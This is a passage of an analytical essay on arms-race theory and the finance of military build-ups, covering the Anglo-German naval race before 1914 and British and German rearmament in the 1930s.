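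If two equally armed countries both strictly prefer peace, one of them can trim its forces a little without provoking an attack, and it will, because arms are expensive. This incentive to cut lasts until war is as good as peace. But at that point each country must also hold exactly the arms it would choose if war were certain, since otherwise it would do better to arm differently and attack. The two conditions hold at the same level of arms only in special cases.

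The outcome instead depends on the cost of war. If war is ruinous, countries stay at peace. If it costs little, even evenly matched countries attack each other to avoid spending on arms later. In between, Jackson and Morelli find that countries must choose unpredictably among at least three kinds of arms level. Doves spend little, never attack and are sometimes attacked. Hawks spend a lot and sometimes attack doves. Deterrents spend a middling amount, more than they would need against a dove but enough to keep a hawk from attacking. In this middle case, peace may last a very long time, but war eventually breaks out.

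Taken literally, this means governments choose their defence budgets by lottery. Jackson and Morelli offer a more natural reading, in which each country arms without knowing which opponent it will face, and different countries choose different levels of arms. Their result also depends on countries looking only at current forces, so one that trims its army this year can't be punished for it later. Rivals who remember such cuts and punish them could keep the peace even where this result rules it out.

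Counterintuitively, they find that wars become less frequent when extra arms do more to raise the chance of winning, because both sides are more likely to choose forces that offset each other. The rivals may also spend more, so the added peace is not necessarily a benefit.

Bargaining has a similar side effect in the model. As binding settlements become easier to reach, there is more peace overall, but also a wider spread of arms levels and more confrontations between hawks and doves that would end in war if talks failed. Countries may even arm more heavily to strengthen their bargaining position. Jackson and Morelli compared these predictions with the Correlates of War, a collection of data on states and their conflicts, for 1816 to 2000 and found that all of them matched the trend. This is weak support, because many other things changed over that period, including the number of states and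 the availability of nuclear weapons.

### Whether a better offence is always worse

Bressler and colleagues extended Fearon's model to cover what happens after peace fails, and they conclude that states' welfare first falls and then rises as offensive advantage grows. Fearon's condition seems to imply that it would only fall. States are best off when defence is very strong, because keeping the peace then takes little military spending. They are worst off in the middle, where peace requires heavy arms and wars are long. They do better again when offence is very strong, because war is likely but short, and the winner no longer needs to arm.

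Rivals spend most when attack and defence are evenly balanced, partly because arms affect the outcome most there. For two equal rivals with a decisiveness of 1, adding 1 per cent more arms then raises the chance of victory by about a quarter of a percentage point. With a ten-to-one advantage for either attack or defence, the same increase adds only about 0.08 points, because the outcome depends mostly on who attacks, so each side has less reason to put resources into the war. A strong offence also reduces spending because it makes battles decisive, so there are fewer of them.

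Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with two periods of warring states. Japan's warlords fought from about 1467 to 1600, and for most of that time none of them could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and better military organization then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and more than two and a half centuries of peace followed. China's states fought from 475 BC to 221 BC, when the state of Qin, helped by better siege methods, completed a nine-year conquest of its rivals. These cases fit the right-hand side of the U, but in both the winner unified the whole system. A conqueror that still faces other great powers must keep paying for arms, which removes much of the benefit of conquest.

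Bressler and colleagues also urge caution because governments have often believed that attack was easier than it was, which is a problem for any theory that treats war as an escape from military spending. Japan in Korea in 1592, Austria-Hungary in Serbia in 1914, Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980 all expected quick victories and got long wars of attrition. A government that overrates its chances may go to war to escape military spending it could have sustained for decades, and end up with total mobilization anyway. Bressler and colleagues rank union by agreement, like that of the American states, above conquest because it removes the need to arm against each other without requiring a war.

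### What the calculations leave out

Nearly all these models have two states of equal size. A richer state can buy the same force at a lower burden, and it may be able to deter a poorer one by spending more than the poorer one can match. The models also leave out allies and third parties. War might leave even the victor vulnerable to a neighbour, and the table does not include this reason not to attack.

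In most of the models, a state also has to buy its whole force again every year. Tanks and warships last for decades, and Fearon (2011) accounts for this in *Arming and Arms Races*, where arms build up over time. A large existing stock makes it harder to gain a decisive lead in a single year. The break-out in the table is also extreme because no government has ever moved its entire output into arms in one year without its rival noticing. Slower conversion or earlier warning reduces the attacker's chance of success, and therefore the burden needed to deter it.

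The largest omission from these models is politics. The governments in them own everything their countries produce and can spend it as they like, so all they give up by building a warship is the consumption it displaces. Real governments have to get the money from taxpayers and lenders, who may refuse to pay long before the models would have a government stop building ships.

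## Taxes, debt and the end of Germany's naval challenge

Before 1914, Germany ran short of money for an arms race while spending only a few per cent of its output on arms. It had set out to challenge the British navy, and Britain responded by building ships faster. Just over ten years after the first German naval programme, ministers in Berlin were arguing over whether the country could afford to continue.

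### From the first Navy Law to the dreadnought

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, planned a fleet smaller than Britain's. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), he thought Germany needed two capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every three British ones. He expected this ratio to give Germany a fair chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, so that Britain would prefer to treat Germany as an equal overseas. The Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900 set the size of the fleet and the age at which Germany would replace each ship, so building could continue for years without a new vote on the total.

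In 1906 Britain completed the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily gunned than its predecessors that it made them obsolete. Britain's large stock of older ships lost much of its value, which gave Germany a chance to catch up, but each new ship now cost far more. Germany also had to widen the canal between the North Sea and the Baltic, because the new ships did not fit through it. Its naval budget rose 62 per cent, from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909.

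An amendment to the Navy Law in 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and another in 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. The 1908 amendment also shortened the service life of a capital ship from 25 years to 20, which raised the number of replacements a fleet of sixty ships needs from 2.4 a year to three. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, insists that this amendment did not add a single ship to the planned fleet, which is true but misleading, because every replacement was a dreadnought and Britain therefore faced more modern ships sooner.

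The British government also suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its law allowed. During the "Navy Scare" of 1909, Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts in one year, twice the German rate.

Under the 1908 amendment, the German rate was due to fall to two ships a year from 1912. In 1911, Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and backed down after a British warning, which gave Tirpitz a reason to resist the reduction. He asked for three extra ships, and the chancellor cut the request to two during negotiations that included a visit to Berlin by Richard Haldane, the British war minister. The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed the new amendment in 1912 by a large majority. It also kept three squadrons in permanent service instead of two, so 50% more ships would be ready to fight at short notice, though Tirpitz calls the amendment insubstantial.

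Haldane's visit was the most serious attempt to stop the race by agreement. According to Bönker, it never had a chance. Britain wanted to keep its clear lead while spending less, and Tirpitz could block any agreement that accepted this lead.

Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, against 26 for Germany. Germany would have needed 30 to have two ships for every three of Britain's. The shortfall of four equalled only one year's building at the 1908 rate, but Britain was setting its own programme with the German one in view and would very likely have built more if Germany had.

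### Whether Britain was racing Germany

Some historians doubt that Germany mattered this much to Britain. Bönker argues that until well after 1906, British naval planners worried more about France and Russia, about defending a worldwide empire, and about keeping costs down than about Germany. Germany became the main concern only after Japan had destroyed Russian sea power in the war of 1904–05 and Britain had settled its quarrels with France and Russia. Many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the race even for the later years, while historians of German policy still think the challenge was serious.

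The doubts are strongest for the period before 1908. Britain would have needed a large modern fleet in 1906 whatever Germany did, so much of its early building would have gone ahead even if Germany had built less. The eight ships of 1909 are much harder to explain without Germany.

Germany's long-term naval laws made its programme slow to respond to British building. In Richardson's model, a strong British reaction and a weak German one would produce a stable race. The naval race did stop well short of exhausting either country, but the German reaction was weak largely because the money had run out.

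Eloranta (2007), in *From the great illusion to the Great War*, studied military spending in a system of sixteen countries between 1870 and 1913. He found that the great powers responded rationally to threats from perceived enemies, but also that British and American reluctance to spend encouraged other states to spend more. A model of two navies in the North Sea cannot capture this effect.

### Why Germany ran short at 4 per cent

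By the usual estimates, Britain spent about 3 per cent of its output on the military in 1913, and Germany about 4 per cent. These estimates vary by up to a percentage point, depending on the definitions of output and military spending. Germany spent roughly 1 per cent of its output on the navy alone in 1909.

Four per cent of output was a much heavier burden for a German government then than it would be now. Total public spending was only about a tenth of output, so around two-fifths of it went to the armed forces. The Reich, the central government, had to find this money, but its powers to tax were narrow. It collected tariffs, indirect taxes on goods such as tobacco and spirits, and contributions from the federal states, and had to borrow the rest. The states kept the income tax and did not want to share it.

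Each new battleship therefore meant more public debt or higher prices for ordinary households, unless the Reich found a way to tax property. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow tried to do this with an inheritance tax in the finance reform of 1908–09. Rich landowners fought the tax because they feared for their privileges, and the Reichstag rejected it and raised mainly indirect taxes instead. The defeat was one reason Bülow resigned in July 1909.

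By then Bülow had lost faith in the naval programme as well. He asked Tirpitz whether Germany would have anything to fear if Britain attacked before the fleet was ready, and Tirpitz admitted that the navy would still have no chance. Bülow concluded that in the long run even Germany could not pay for both a strong army and a strong navy, and that only the army could defend it against France and Russia. Tirpitz kept the Kaiser's support and continued the programme.

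Britain had the same quarrel in 1909, with the opposite result. The Liberal government's People's Budget raised the income tax, added a supertax on large incomes and proposed new taxes on land, to pay for both dreadnoughts and old-age pensions. The House of Lords, where landowners were strong, rejected it. The government fought two general elections in 1910, passed its budget, and then took away the Lords' power to block money bills. Bönker reads the episode as a sign that Britain could raise whatever it needed to stay ahead, even if doing so caused a constitutional crisis.

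Britain was also surrounded by sea and needed only a small army, so it could spend more than half of its military budget on the navy. Germany had land frontiers with both France and Russia, so it could never do that for long.

### The money moved to the army

If only the navies are counted, the race settled at a moderate level, roughly as the more optimistic models predict. After 1909 neither Britain nor Germany came near a spiral, and their rivalry at sea was weakening by 1912.

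Germany's total military spending kept rising, however. The Reich passed laws to enlarge the army in 1912 and 1913, and the second brought the largest peacetime increase in the army's size up to then. France responded by lengthening military service from two years to three, and Russia planned a large expansion of its own. Between 1908 and 1913, the military spending of the six European great powers rose by about 50 per cent. The jump in German spending in the last year of Richardson's data was part of this land arms race.

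To pay for the 1913 law, the Reich imposed a special levy on property and large incomes, which raised about a billion marks over three years. That was some 2 per cent of one year's output and more than twice the naval budget of 1909. A parliament that had refused an inheritance tax four years earlier agreed to tax the rich directly once the danger seemed great enough. The limit on German taxes could therefore move, but the Reich had raised it only through a one-time levy that it could not easily repeat every few years.

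Historians disagree about what kind of limit this was. Niall Ferguson (1994), in *Public Finance and National Security*, argues that Germany could and should have spent more on defence before 1914. Its economy was strong enough, and it did not lack militarist feeling. In his account, two groups one would hardly expect to hold back a German army, the Prussian Conservatives and the defenders of states' rights, together limited the Reich's revenue and so the size of its army.

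The political scientist Patrick McDonald puts more weight on the financial limit itself. In his 2011 article *Complicating Commitment*, he argues that the arms race on land had exhausted Germany's financial means, which made war more attractive than trying to keep up.

The wartime record supports Ferguson's view of what the economy could bear. By 1917 German governments were spending nearly three-fifths of output. The war economy ran on loans and inflation and ended in hunger, so it does not show what Germany could have sustained in peacetime, but the country could clearly have spent much more than 4 per cent. McDonald's argument, however, requires only that German leaders saw no way to get the money in time, not that the economy was exhausted.

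There is good evidence that Germany's leaders saw it this way. In May 1914, as Ferguson recounts, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told his Austrian counterpart that Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. Soon afterwards he told the foreign secretary that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still more or less win one. The Kaiser and the civilian leaders adopted the same reasoning over the following weeks. Moltke wanted a war and had reason to make Germany's prospects look bleak, so his words are better evidence of what persuaded others than of the actual balance of forces.

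Germany's arms burden was light, but its leaders expected to fall behind because their political system would not let spending grow, and they preferred to fight before that happened. This differs from the theory that states go to war to escape a crushing arms bill. Tax resistance kept the burden far below total mobilization in peacetime, but it may also have helped cause the war that led to total mobilization.

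Ferguson concludes, paradoxically, that higher German military spending could have made war less likely in 1914. But France and Russia might have matched it. Germany would then have spent more without feeling any safer, and the years before 1914 would look much more like an arms spiral.

Some accounts question whether the arms race drove these decisions. Military Strategy Magazine describes a common view that Germany made its key choices out of fear of falling behind the Entente, the group of powers around France and Russia, but says the idea that arms races become self-sustaining needs closer examination. Bönker judges that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, but that its outcome fed a panic among German elites about losing Germany's place as a world power. He considers this panic a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914.

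### How large build-ups usually are, and who pays

One case cannot show how far military build-ups usually go. Two recent datasets cover many more cases, but they also include build-ups that were not part of an arms race.

*How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup?* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025), a policy brief from the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, uses the budgets of 22 countries over up to 150 years. It counts a build-up as starting when the military burden grows by at least 6.8 per cent of its own size for two years running. *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, looks at periods in which the burden, averaged over two years, rises by at least one percentage point of GDP.

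| Data | Build-ups | Average rise (% of GDP) | Average length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 countries, 1870–2020, without the world wars | 113 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Up to 164 economies, 1946–2024 | 215 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| The same, peacetime only | 116 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| The same, all build-ups, by a rule like Kiel's | 329 | 1.1 | nearly 6 |

The length of a build-up depends heavily on the definition, as the last row shows. The size is less uncertain, although the IMF study gives the peacetime average as 2.1 points in one place and about 1.7 in another. The study counts a build-up as peacetime if there was no fighting on the country's own soil, so its peacetime build-ups include the American one that began in 1965, during the Vietnam War.

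All these averages are small compared with total mobilization. A country that started at 3 per cent would need about eighteen average peacetime build-ups in a row, with no cuts between them, to reach 40 per cent. Cuts usually do come, and in 55 of the 116 peacetime cases the burden was back at its old level within ten years.

Foreign threats did not make build-ups noticeably larger. The IMF study used GPT-5, a language model, to sort the 116 peacetime build-ups by motive, and staff checked each answer by hand. In 59 cases, the main cause was a foreign threat or an alliance, and there was no domestic conflict or commodity boom. These build-ups were on average about the same size as peacetime build-ups in general, though the average may hide a few very large ones.

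Governments seldom raise taxes enough at first to cover the full increase in military spending. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) finds that borrowing typically covers about two-thirds of the increase. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) reports that public debt grows by about 7 per cent of GDP within three years, and that taxes contribute more in later years. Taxpayer resistance is therefore more likely to end a build-up than to prevent one. Counting from the law of 1900, Germany's naval programme had run for eight years when the Reich's finances reached a crisis.

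The studies disagree about whether governments cut civilian spending when they rearm. *Guns and Butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2026) finds little evidence of cuts to social spending. *Funding and Defunding Military Spending* (Bolouri, Lohse and Qari), which covers 167 countries since 1817, finds that larger build-ups bring deeper civilian cuts, and that heavily indebted governments turn to taxes and cuts because they have less room to borrow. The results may differ because the Kiel data in *Guns and Butter* cover only about twenty countries, while the larger sample includes many that lenders trust less.

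Taxes raised for a build-up tend to outlast the danger. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025) reports that more than a decade after a build-up began, average tax revenue was still 20 to 30 per cent above its starting level, and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher. Governments rarely repealed a new tax completely. A state that has been through one build-up can therefore pay for the next more easily, and few governments since have had to finance an arms race with tax powers as narrow as the Reich's.

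## Rearmament in the 1930s in Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany armed against each other again in the 1930s, but this time the German government had little trouble raising money at home. After Adolf Hitler took power in 1933, no elected parliament could refuse him a tax and no federal state could keep the income tax for itself. Germany armed about as fast as its economy allowed. Britain still had a strong tax system, but its government tried to spend no more than it could keep up for years.

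### The two burdens compared

The German burdens in the table come from an article in the student journal *Populo Spring 2019* (2019). The British burdens for three financial years, which begin in April, come from the economist Duncan Weldon's *The fourth arm of defence* in Engelsberg Ideas. Entries marked "about" or "under" are estimates that divide official spending by the output implied by Weldon's figures. The last column comes from the History Learning Site (2012), a teaching website and the least reliable of the three sources.

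| Year | Germany, *Populo Spring 2019* (% of GNP) | Britain, Engelsberg Ideas and estimates (% of GDP) | Britain, History Learning Site (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | no figure | under 3 | no figure |
| 1933 | 3 | under 3 | no figure |
| 1934 | 6 | 2.8 | no figure |
| 1935 | 8 | about 3.2 | 2 |
| 1936 | 13 | about 4.1 | 5 |
| 1937 | 13 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 1938 | 17 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 1939 | 23 | no figure | 22 |

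*What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (Tinline, 2026) gives lower estimates for Britain, at 2.5 per cent for 1935 and 3.8 per cent for 1937. Different definitions of output and defence spending probably explain most of the gap. On all these figures, Germany's burden was roughly twice Britain's or more in every year from 1934 to 1938. The 1939 row covers both peace and war, because the two countries were at war from September.

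Germany rearmed first. Its military burden rose from 3 to 13 per cent between 1933 and 1936, while Britain's rose from under 3 to about 4, so Germany can hardly have been reacting to British arms. In Richardson's model, the early German build-up came from the grievance term. Hitler wanted to overturn the peace settlement of 1919 and conquer land in Eastern Europe, and he would have armed for that even if his neighbours were weak. Britain reacted to Germany late, and each side's arming clearly affected the other's only toward the end of the decade.

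By then Britain and France were well behind Germany in rearmament. In March 1937 the British government told parliament that it planned to spend £257 million on defence that year and that France planned to spend the equivalent of £172 million (Hansard, 1937). Germany spent 11.7 billion marks in 1937, or about £950 million at the official exchange rate. That rate overvalued the mark, but Germany probably still outspent Britain and France combined.

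Germany could rearm quickly partly because its economy was recovering from a very deep slump. Output rose by 46 billion marks between 1933 and 1938, and the increase in military spending took 15 billion of that, about a third. The output left for other uses still grew each year. In 1939, military spending took about half of the year's growth.

### Economic strength as a fourth arm

British planners expected another war with Germany to resemble the First World War. Germany would start out stronger on land and in the air, but Britain and France would have stronger navies and more wealth. If the two countries survived the opening attack, they could outproduce Germany and win. The Treasury, the British finance ministry, therefore treated economic stability as a "fourth arm of defence", beside the navy, the army and the air force.

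The argument for rearming slowly was that Britain had to save its gold and foreign investments to pay for imports in a long war. It imported much of its food and raw materials, and in a long war it would also need American machinery and weapons. It could pay for these with exports, with gold or by selling its foreign investments, but probably not with American loans, because a US law of 1934 barred private lending to governments that had defaulted on their First World War debts, as Britain had. Rearmament reduced Britain's ability to pay before a war had even begun. A factory that switched from making textile machines for export to making gun mountings no longer earned foreign currency, and the gun mountings needed imported metal. A government that armed too quickly in 1936 might therefore run out of gold in the third year of a war and lose as a result.

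The First World War had also left Britain with a heavy debt. According to Engelsberg Ideas, government debt had risen from about 25 to 135 per cent of national income, and the interest cost over £300 million a year for most of the 1920s. From 1919 to 1932 the government kept defence budgets low by assuming that no great war would come within ten years. In the financial year 1936–37, the fixed charge for debt was still £224 million, more than all defence spending, which was £186 million according to Hansard (1937).

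Britain's policy was to outlast Germany. If it spent too fast on rearmament, it might be unable to win a long war, but spending too slowly might let Germany win a short war before Britain's wealth could make a difference. The right pace depended on when war began, which Hitler would largely decide.

### Inskip's ration

The cost of British rearmament kept growing faster than the government planned. *Rearmament to the Rescue?* (Crafts and Mills, 2012) recounts that the Cabinet agreed in early 1936 on a programme of £1,075 million for 1936–40. A year later the government announced that it would need at least £1,500 million over the next five years, and parliament allowed it to borrow £400 million of this.

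In mid-1937 the government asked Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, to review the whole programme. His report of 15 December, *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (Inskip, 1937), put the defence of Britain against air attack and the protection of its trade routes first, the defence of the empire next, and help for allies in Europe last. The army would therefore lack the equipment and ammunition to fight on the continent when a war began. The historian Peden notes in *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* that Inskip admitted Britain might have to improvise an army if Germany were about to overrun France. The Cabinet accepted the report a week later and told the three services to fit their plans into £1,500 million.

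Inskip's second report for the UK Cabinet, *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1938), found that the services now wanted up to £1,811 million, and that other defence costs would bring the total close to £2,000 million. The extra money would not buy a larger programme than the one already under discussion. Part of the increase came from higher prices and wages, but more of it came from new items that the services kept adding.

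The air force's request was part of an arms race with Germany. The Air Ministry wanted 1,350 bombers because it expected Germany to have that many within a few months, by the summer of 1938. But Britain could not have that many with full crews and reserves until 1941, three years later, and by then Germany would probably have considerably more. To afford even this, the ministry had cut its planned war reserves for everything except fighters from sixteen weeks' supply to about nine.

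Inskip proposed a ration of £1,570 million for the three services. The table compares his illustrative yearly split with the higher version of the services' requests.

| Financial year | Services' requests (£ million) | Inskip's ration (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1937–38 | 278.2 | 265 |
| 1938–39 | 359.7 | 355 |
| 1939–40 | 417.5 | 370 |
| 1940–41 | 395.5 | 310 |
| 1941–42 | 360.1 | 270 |
| Total | 1,811.0 | 1,570 |

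The ration hardly reduced spending in 1938–39, and most of the cuts fell after March 1940. Inskip doubted that industry could deliver much more in 1938 anyway, because it was short of skilled workers, armour plate and optical instruments. Going faster would require the government to compel firms and workers, as in wartime. He openly recommended putting off the hard choice for up to two years, in the hope that diplomacy would make it unnecessary.

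He also thought £1,900–2,000 million was too much because nothing deterred an attacker more than Britain's stability, and the deterrent would be gone if other countries saw signs of strain. Yet that sum averages only about 8 per cent of British output in 1938–39, and within five years Britain was spending several times that share. His "breaking strain" was the most that a peacetime government thought it could raise without controls over industry and labour, and it was far below what the country could physically produce.

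Financial limits also influenced foreign policy. Inskip concluded that Britain could not afford to prepare in peacetime for war against Germany, Italy and Japan at once, and so had to reduce the number of its enemies. The Cabinet had reached the same conclusion in December, when it noted that limited funds made it desirable to follow up recent talks with Hitler. The cost of rearmament was one of several reasons for those talks.

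### How the ration collapsed

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, a month after the second report, and the British government then dropped its rule that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade. Peden reports that defence spending rose 50 per cent in 1938–39 to £382.5 million, slightly above the ration. Not all the services had followed Inskip's priorities. The army had cut its anti-aircraft units by more than it cut the force it hoped to send abroad.

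British policy changed more sharply in early 1939. In February the government moved to double the limit on defence borrowing to £800 million (Hansard, 1939). That month Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, reluctantly agreed to equip the regular army for a war on the Continent, because Germany's gains at Munich had deprived France of the Czech army's support. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March. Chamberlain then doubled the number of divisions in the Territorial Army, the part-time reserve, and in the spring the government agreed to create a Ministry of Supply and introduce conscription.

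The government was then planning to spend about £580 million in 1939–40, over 50 per cent more than Inskip's ration for that year and nearly 12 per cent of the previous year's output. It had decided that war was now so likely and so close that it mattered more than solvency in 1942, though it had not found a better way to pay.

### Whether Britain should have armed faster

Winston Churchill, then a backbench MP, had wanted a different policy from the start. In July 1936, according to Tinline, he suggested devoting up to 30 per cent of industrial capacity to arms under a form of emergency powers. Chamberlain replied in private that this would damage British trade so badly that it would take generations to recover. Later critics have focused on the army. The historian Michael Howard described Inskip's policy as leaving Britain with no liability at all toward its allies on the Continent, and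 Germany overran France in 1940.

Peden defends the Treasury. The economist John Maynard Keynes identified the balance of payments as the central problem, although historians of Howard's generation assumed he could have shown the government how to spend more without strain. Rearmament diverted industry from exports and increased imports, and from the spring of 1938 investors also moved their money abroad. Britain's gold stock fell from about £800 million to £500 million in little over a year. By the summer of 1939 the government was considering near-wartime controls over private investment.

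Peden concedes that the lack of an army weakened British diplomacy and discouraged possible allies, and that ministers would probably have taken greater risks in 1938 had they known when war would come. But more production for the army then would have meant less for the air force. The slow start also helped by concentrating money on air defence, and the number of fighter squadrons with the most modern aircraft rose from six at the time of Munich to 26 a year later.

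The critics also argue that Britain had idle capacity. Many workers were still unemployed, so they could make arms without reducing the production of other goods. Economists usually measure this effect with the multiplier, the amount by which total output rises when the government spends another pound. Arms spending raises civilian output if the multiplier is above one and lowers it if the multiplier is below one. An earlier study by Mark Thomas had estimated the multiplier for British rearmament at about 1.6.

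Crafts and Mills thought such estimates were too high, partly because they came from models that assumed little crowding out. They also noted that firms respond to news of future orders before the government spends anything. They therefore used each quarter's issues of *The Economist* to estimate how much defence spending its readers would have expected over the next five years. In the spring of 1935, for example, they judged that expected spending rose from £34 million a quarter to £44 million, although actual spending had not yet changed. They then measured how output responded to these changes in expectations. They first estimated a multiplier of 0.5 to 0.8. The published version, *Rearmament to the Rescue?* (Crafts and Mills, 2013), gives a range of 0.3 to 0.8.

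If the estimates are right, each £100 million of arms raised total output by £30–80 million and displaced £20–70 million of other output. Idle workers reduced this displacement but did not eliminate it. However, the quarterly news series behind the estimates relies on judgement, and the estimates average over most of the interwar period, including years with little unused capacity.

A related paper, Crafts and Mills (2012), is more critical of the Treasury. It finds that extra government borrowing in the later 1930s would have improved the public finances enough to cover the interest on the new debt. However, the first defence loan sold badly, and according to the Council on Geostrategy, the Bank of England had to support it. The evidence therefore supports the Treasury more strongly on gold and skilled labour than on debt.

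British restraint is hardest to defend in 1934–36, when Britain spent only 3 or 4 per cent of output on defence, had more idle workers than later and was not yet losing gold. Inskip's limits on defence spending came after those years, and his biggest cuts never took effect. Extra aircraft built in 1935 would have been obsolete by 1940, since the Spitfire first flew only in 1936, but extra factories and trained engineers would still have been useful.

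### How Germany paid for its arms

According to *Work creation and rearmament in Germany 1933-1938* (Fremdling and Staeglin, 2015), German rearmament sped up in 1934, two years earlier than some accounts had said. Sanz Bas reports that the central government spent 51.4 billion marks on the military between March 1933 and April 1939, about 70 per cent of its total spending.

The German government hid part of the cost at first. Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, had four industrial firms set up a shell company called Mefo. Arms makers accepted payment in Mefo bills, which were promises to pay later, and the central bank agreed to exchange the bills for cash on request. This let the government buy weapons with new credit that did not appear in the budget. It had issued about 12 billion marks of these bills when it stopped in 1938, nearly a quarter of total military spending. Taxes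 and ordinary borrowing covered the rest.

So much new money would normally have pushed up prices and wages, but the regime had destroyed the trade unions and held wage rates near their slump level, and it later froze prices. It also limited dividends and restricted private firms' access to the bond market, which left banks and insurers with little to buy except government debt. In *Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938*, Albrecht Ritschl finds that the regime deliberately crowded out private demand to make room for arms. Harrison (2019), in *Military Keynesianism*, adds that the recovery had begun in 1932, before Hitler took power, so rearmament cannot be credited with ending the slump. German households consumed less than the recovery would otherwise have allowed, which freed resources for weapons.

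### Shortages of foreign exchange, steel and labour

Germany had to import iron ore, copper, rubber, oil and some of its food, and it needed foreign currency, which the regime could not print, to pay for them. It earned that currency by exporting manufactured goods. Rearmament required more imports and, before long, reduced the money available to pay for them, because it used steel that could have gone into machines for export. Germany's reserves of gold and foreign currency had almost gone by the middle of 1934, and from that autumn the government decided which goods anyone could import.

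Slower rearmament would have eased the problem, as *Populo Spring 2019* argues, but Hitler rejected it. In 1936 he launched the Four-Year Plan to reduce Germany's dependence on imports by producing synthetic fuel and rubber and mining low-grade German ore. The new plants also needed steel and workers, so in the short run they competed with the arms production they were meant to support. The government began to ration steel in 1937, the year the burden in the table stops rising. The pause may be partly an artifact of the data, since German History in Documents and Images' *Armaments Expenditures 1928-1943* describes a rise in every year.

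Germany had reached full employment by about then, and firms began to bid for each other's workers. The annexation of Austria brought gold, ore and unemployed workers, but these were soon used up. In October 1938, just after the Munich agreement, Hermann Göring announced plans to triple arms production. The government soon had to cut the armed forces' steel allocations instead, because it needed exports. In January 1939 the central bank's president, Hjalmar Schacht, and its other directors warned Hitler that unlimited spending was endangering the currency. Hitler dismissed Schacht and most of the others.

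By 1939 the German government could slow rearmament, restrict consumption much more tightly, or seize resources abroad. Slowing rearmament appealed least to Hitler because Britain and France were catching up.

### Whether economic strain led to war

Historians agree that Germany's economy was under strain in 1939, but they disagree about whether the strain affected the date of the war. Timothy Mason, a British Marxist historian, argued that it did. In his account, German workers had regained some power because of full employment. They changed jobs for higher pay, stayed away from work and resisted longer hours. The regime dared not cut their living standards because it feared another revolution like the one in November 1918, so it could neither pay for its arms at home nor give them up. Mason argued that war offered a solution through plunder and foreign labour.

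Richard Overy's *Germany, "Domestic Crisis" and War in 1939* (1987) disputed Tim Mason's argument that a domestic economic crisis helped push Germany into war. Overy found little evidence that the leadership thought it faced a crisis. The state controlled wages, investment and trade, and the shortages were normal for a fast build-up. Hitler expected a short war against Poland and thought that Britain and France would back down. Germany's largest arms programmes were not due to be completed until the 1940s, which suggests that he did not expect a general war in 1939.

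According to notes of a meeting on 22 August 1939, Hitler told his commanders that Germany's economic position would let it hold out for only a few more years. Both sides have to explain this statement. It fits Mason's account, but Hitler was trying to persuade nervous generals, much as Moltke had been trying to persuade civilians in 1914. Hitler also gave other reasons for going to war, including his own irreplaceability and the weakness of the western leaders. Mason has good evidence of discontent but little evidence that it influenced Hitler.

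Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) offers a third account, based on economic pressures but not on fear of revolution. Germany had a head start, but it lacked the foreign exchange and steel to increase arms production again. Britain and France were speeding up and might soon have American industry behind them, so Germany's relative strength would fall from about 1939 onward. Hitler, who interpreted the growing opposition as the work of a Jewish conspiracy, had little to gain by waiting, and his pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 removed the immediate danger of a two-front war.

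Tooze's account fits the evidence best, because it doesn't assume that Germany faced a domestic crisis or that Hitler was indifferent to economics. Hitler had already reasoned this way in November 1937, when he told his senior commanders that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest because its lead in arms would shrink after that. Western rearmament was meant to deter him, but it may have led him to act sooner.

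The case also partly matches the theory that states fight to escape the cost of arming. But that theory describes two governments that would be content with peace and cannot bear that cost, whereas Hitler had wanted a war of conquest since the 1920s. Germany's heavy arms spending resulted from that aim, and the strain it caused mainly affected when he would act.

### Japan, the Soviet Union and the spread of planning

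Two other powers went at least as far as Germany in shifting output to arms. Japan spent about 22 per cent of its national income on the military in 1939, according to Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998). It had been fighting China since 1937, but it was at peace with the United States and, apart from border battles, with the Soviet Union. Civilian restraint on Japan's military spending had failed in February 1936, when rebel officers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had tried to hold the military budget down. His successors gave the army and navy much more money.

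Soviet military spending was about 8 per cent of output in 1937, by Abram Bergson's estimates, and 17 per cent in 1940, the last full year before the German invasion. The Soviet state already owned the factories and set wages, so it could divert output to arms without taxing private owners or persuading them to convert their plants. It was responding to Germany and Japan.

In *Cry Havoc* (2010), Joseph Maiolo argues that the arms race had a momentum that no government controlled. All the powers had learned from the First World War that the best-organized economy would win the next one. Preparing for it therefore meant planning production in peacetime, and each country that did so put pressure on the others to follow. Democratic governments feared that they would have to copy the dictatorships to resist them.

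Chamberlain dreaded a state that would crowd out private industry, and Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, feared that militarism would bring fascism to Britain. By 1939 both had accepted conscription or large-scale rearmament, and the government was moving toward controls it had ruled out a year earlier.

The pressure was weaker in the United States, however. Harrison notes that American defence spending did not exceed 2 per cent of GDP until 1940. For most of the decade, the country hardly took part in the race. Because it had the world's largest economy and an ocean on either side, it could wait longer to rearm than Britain could.

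### One government that meant to fight

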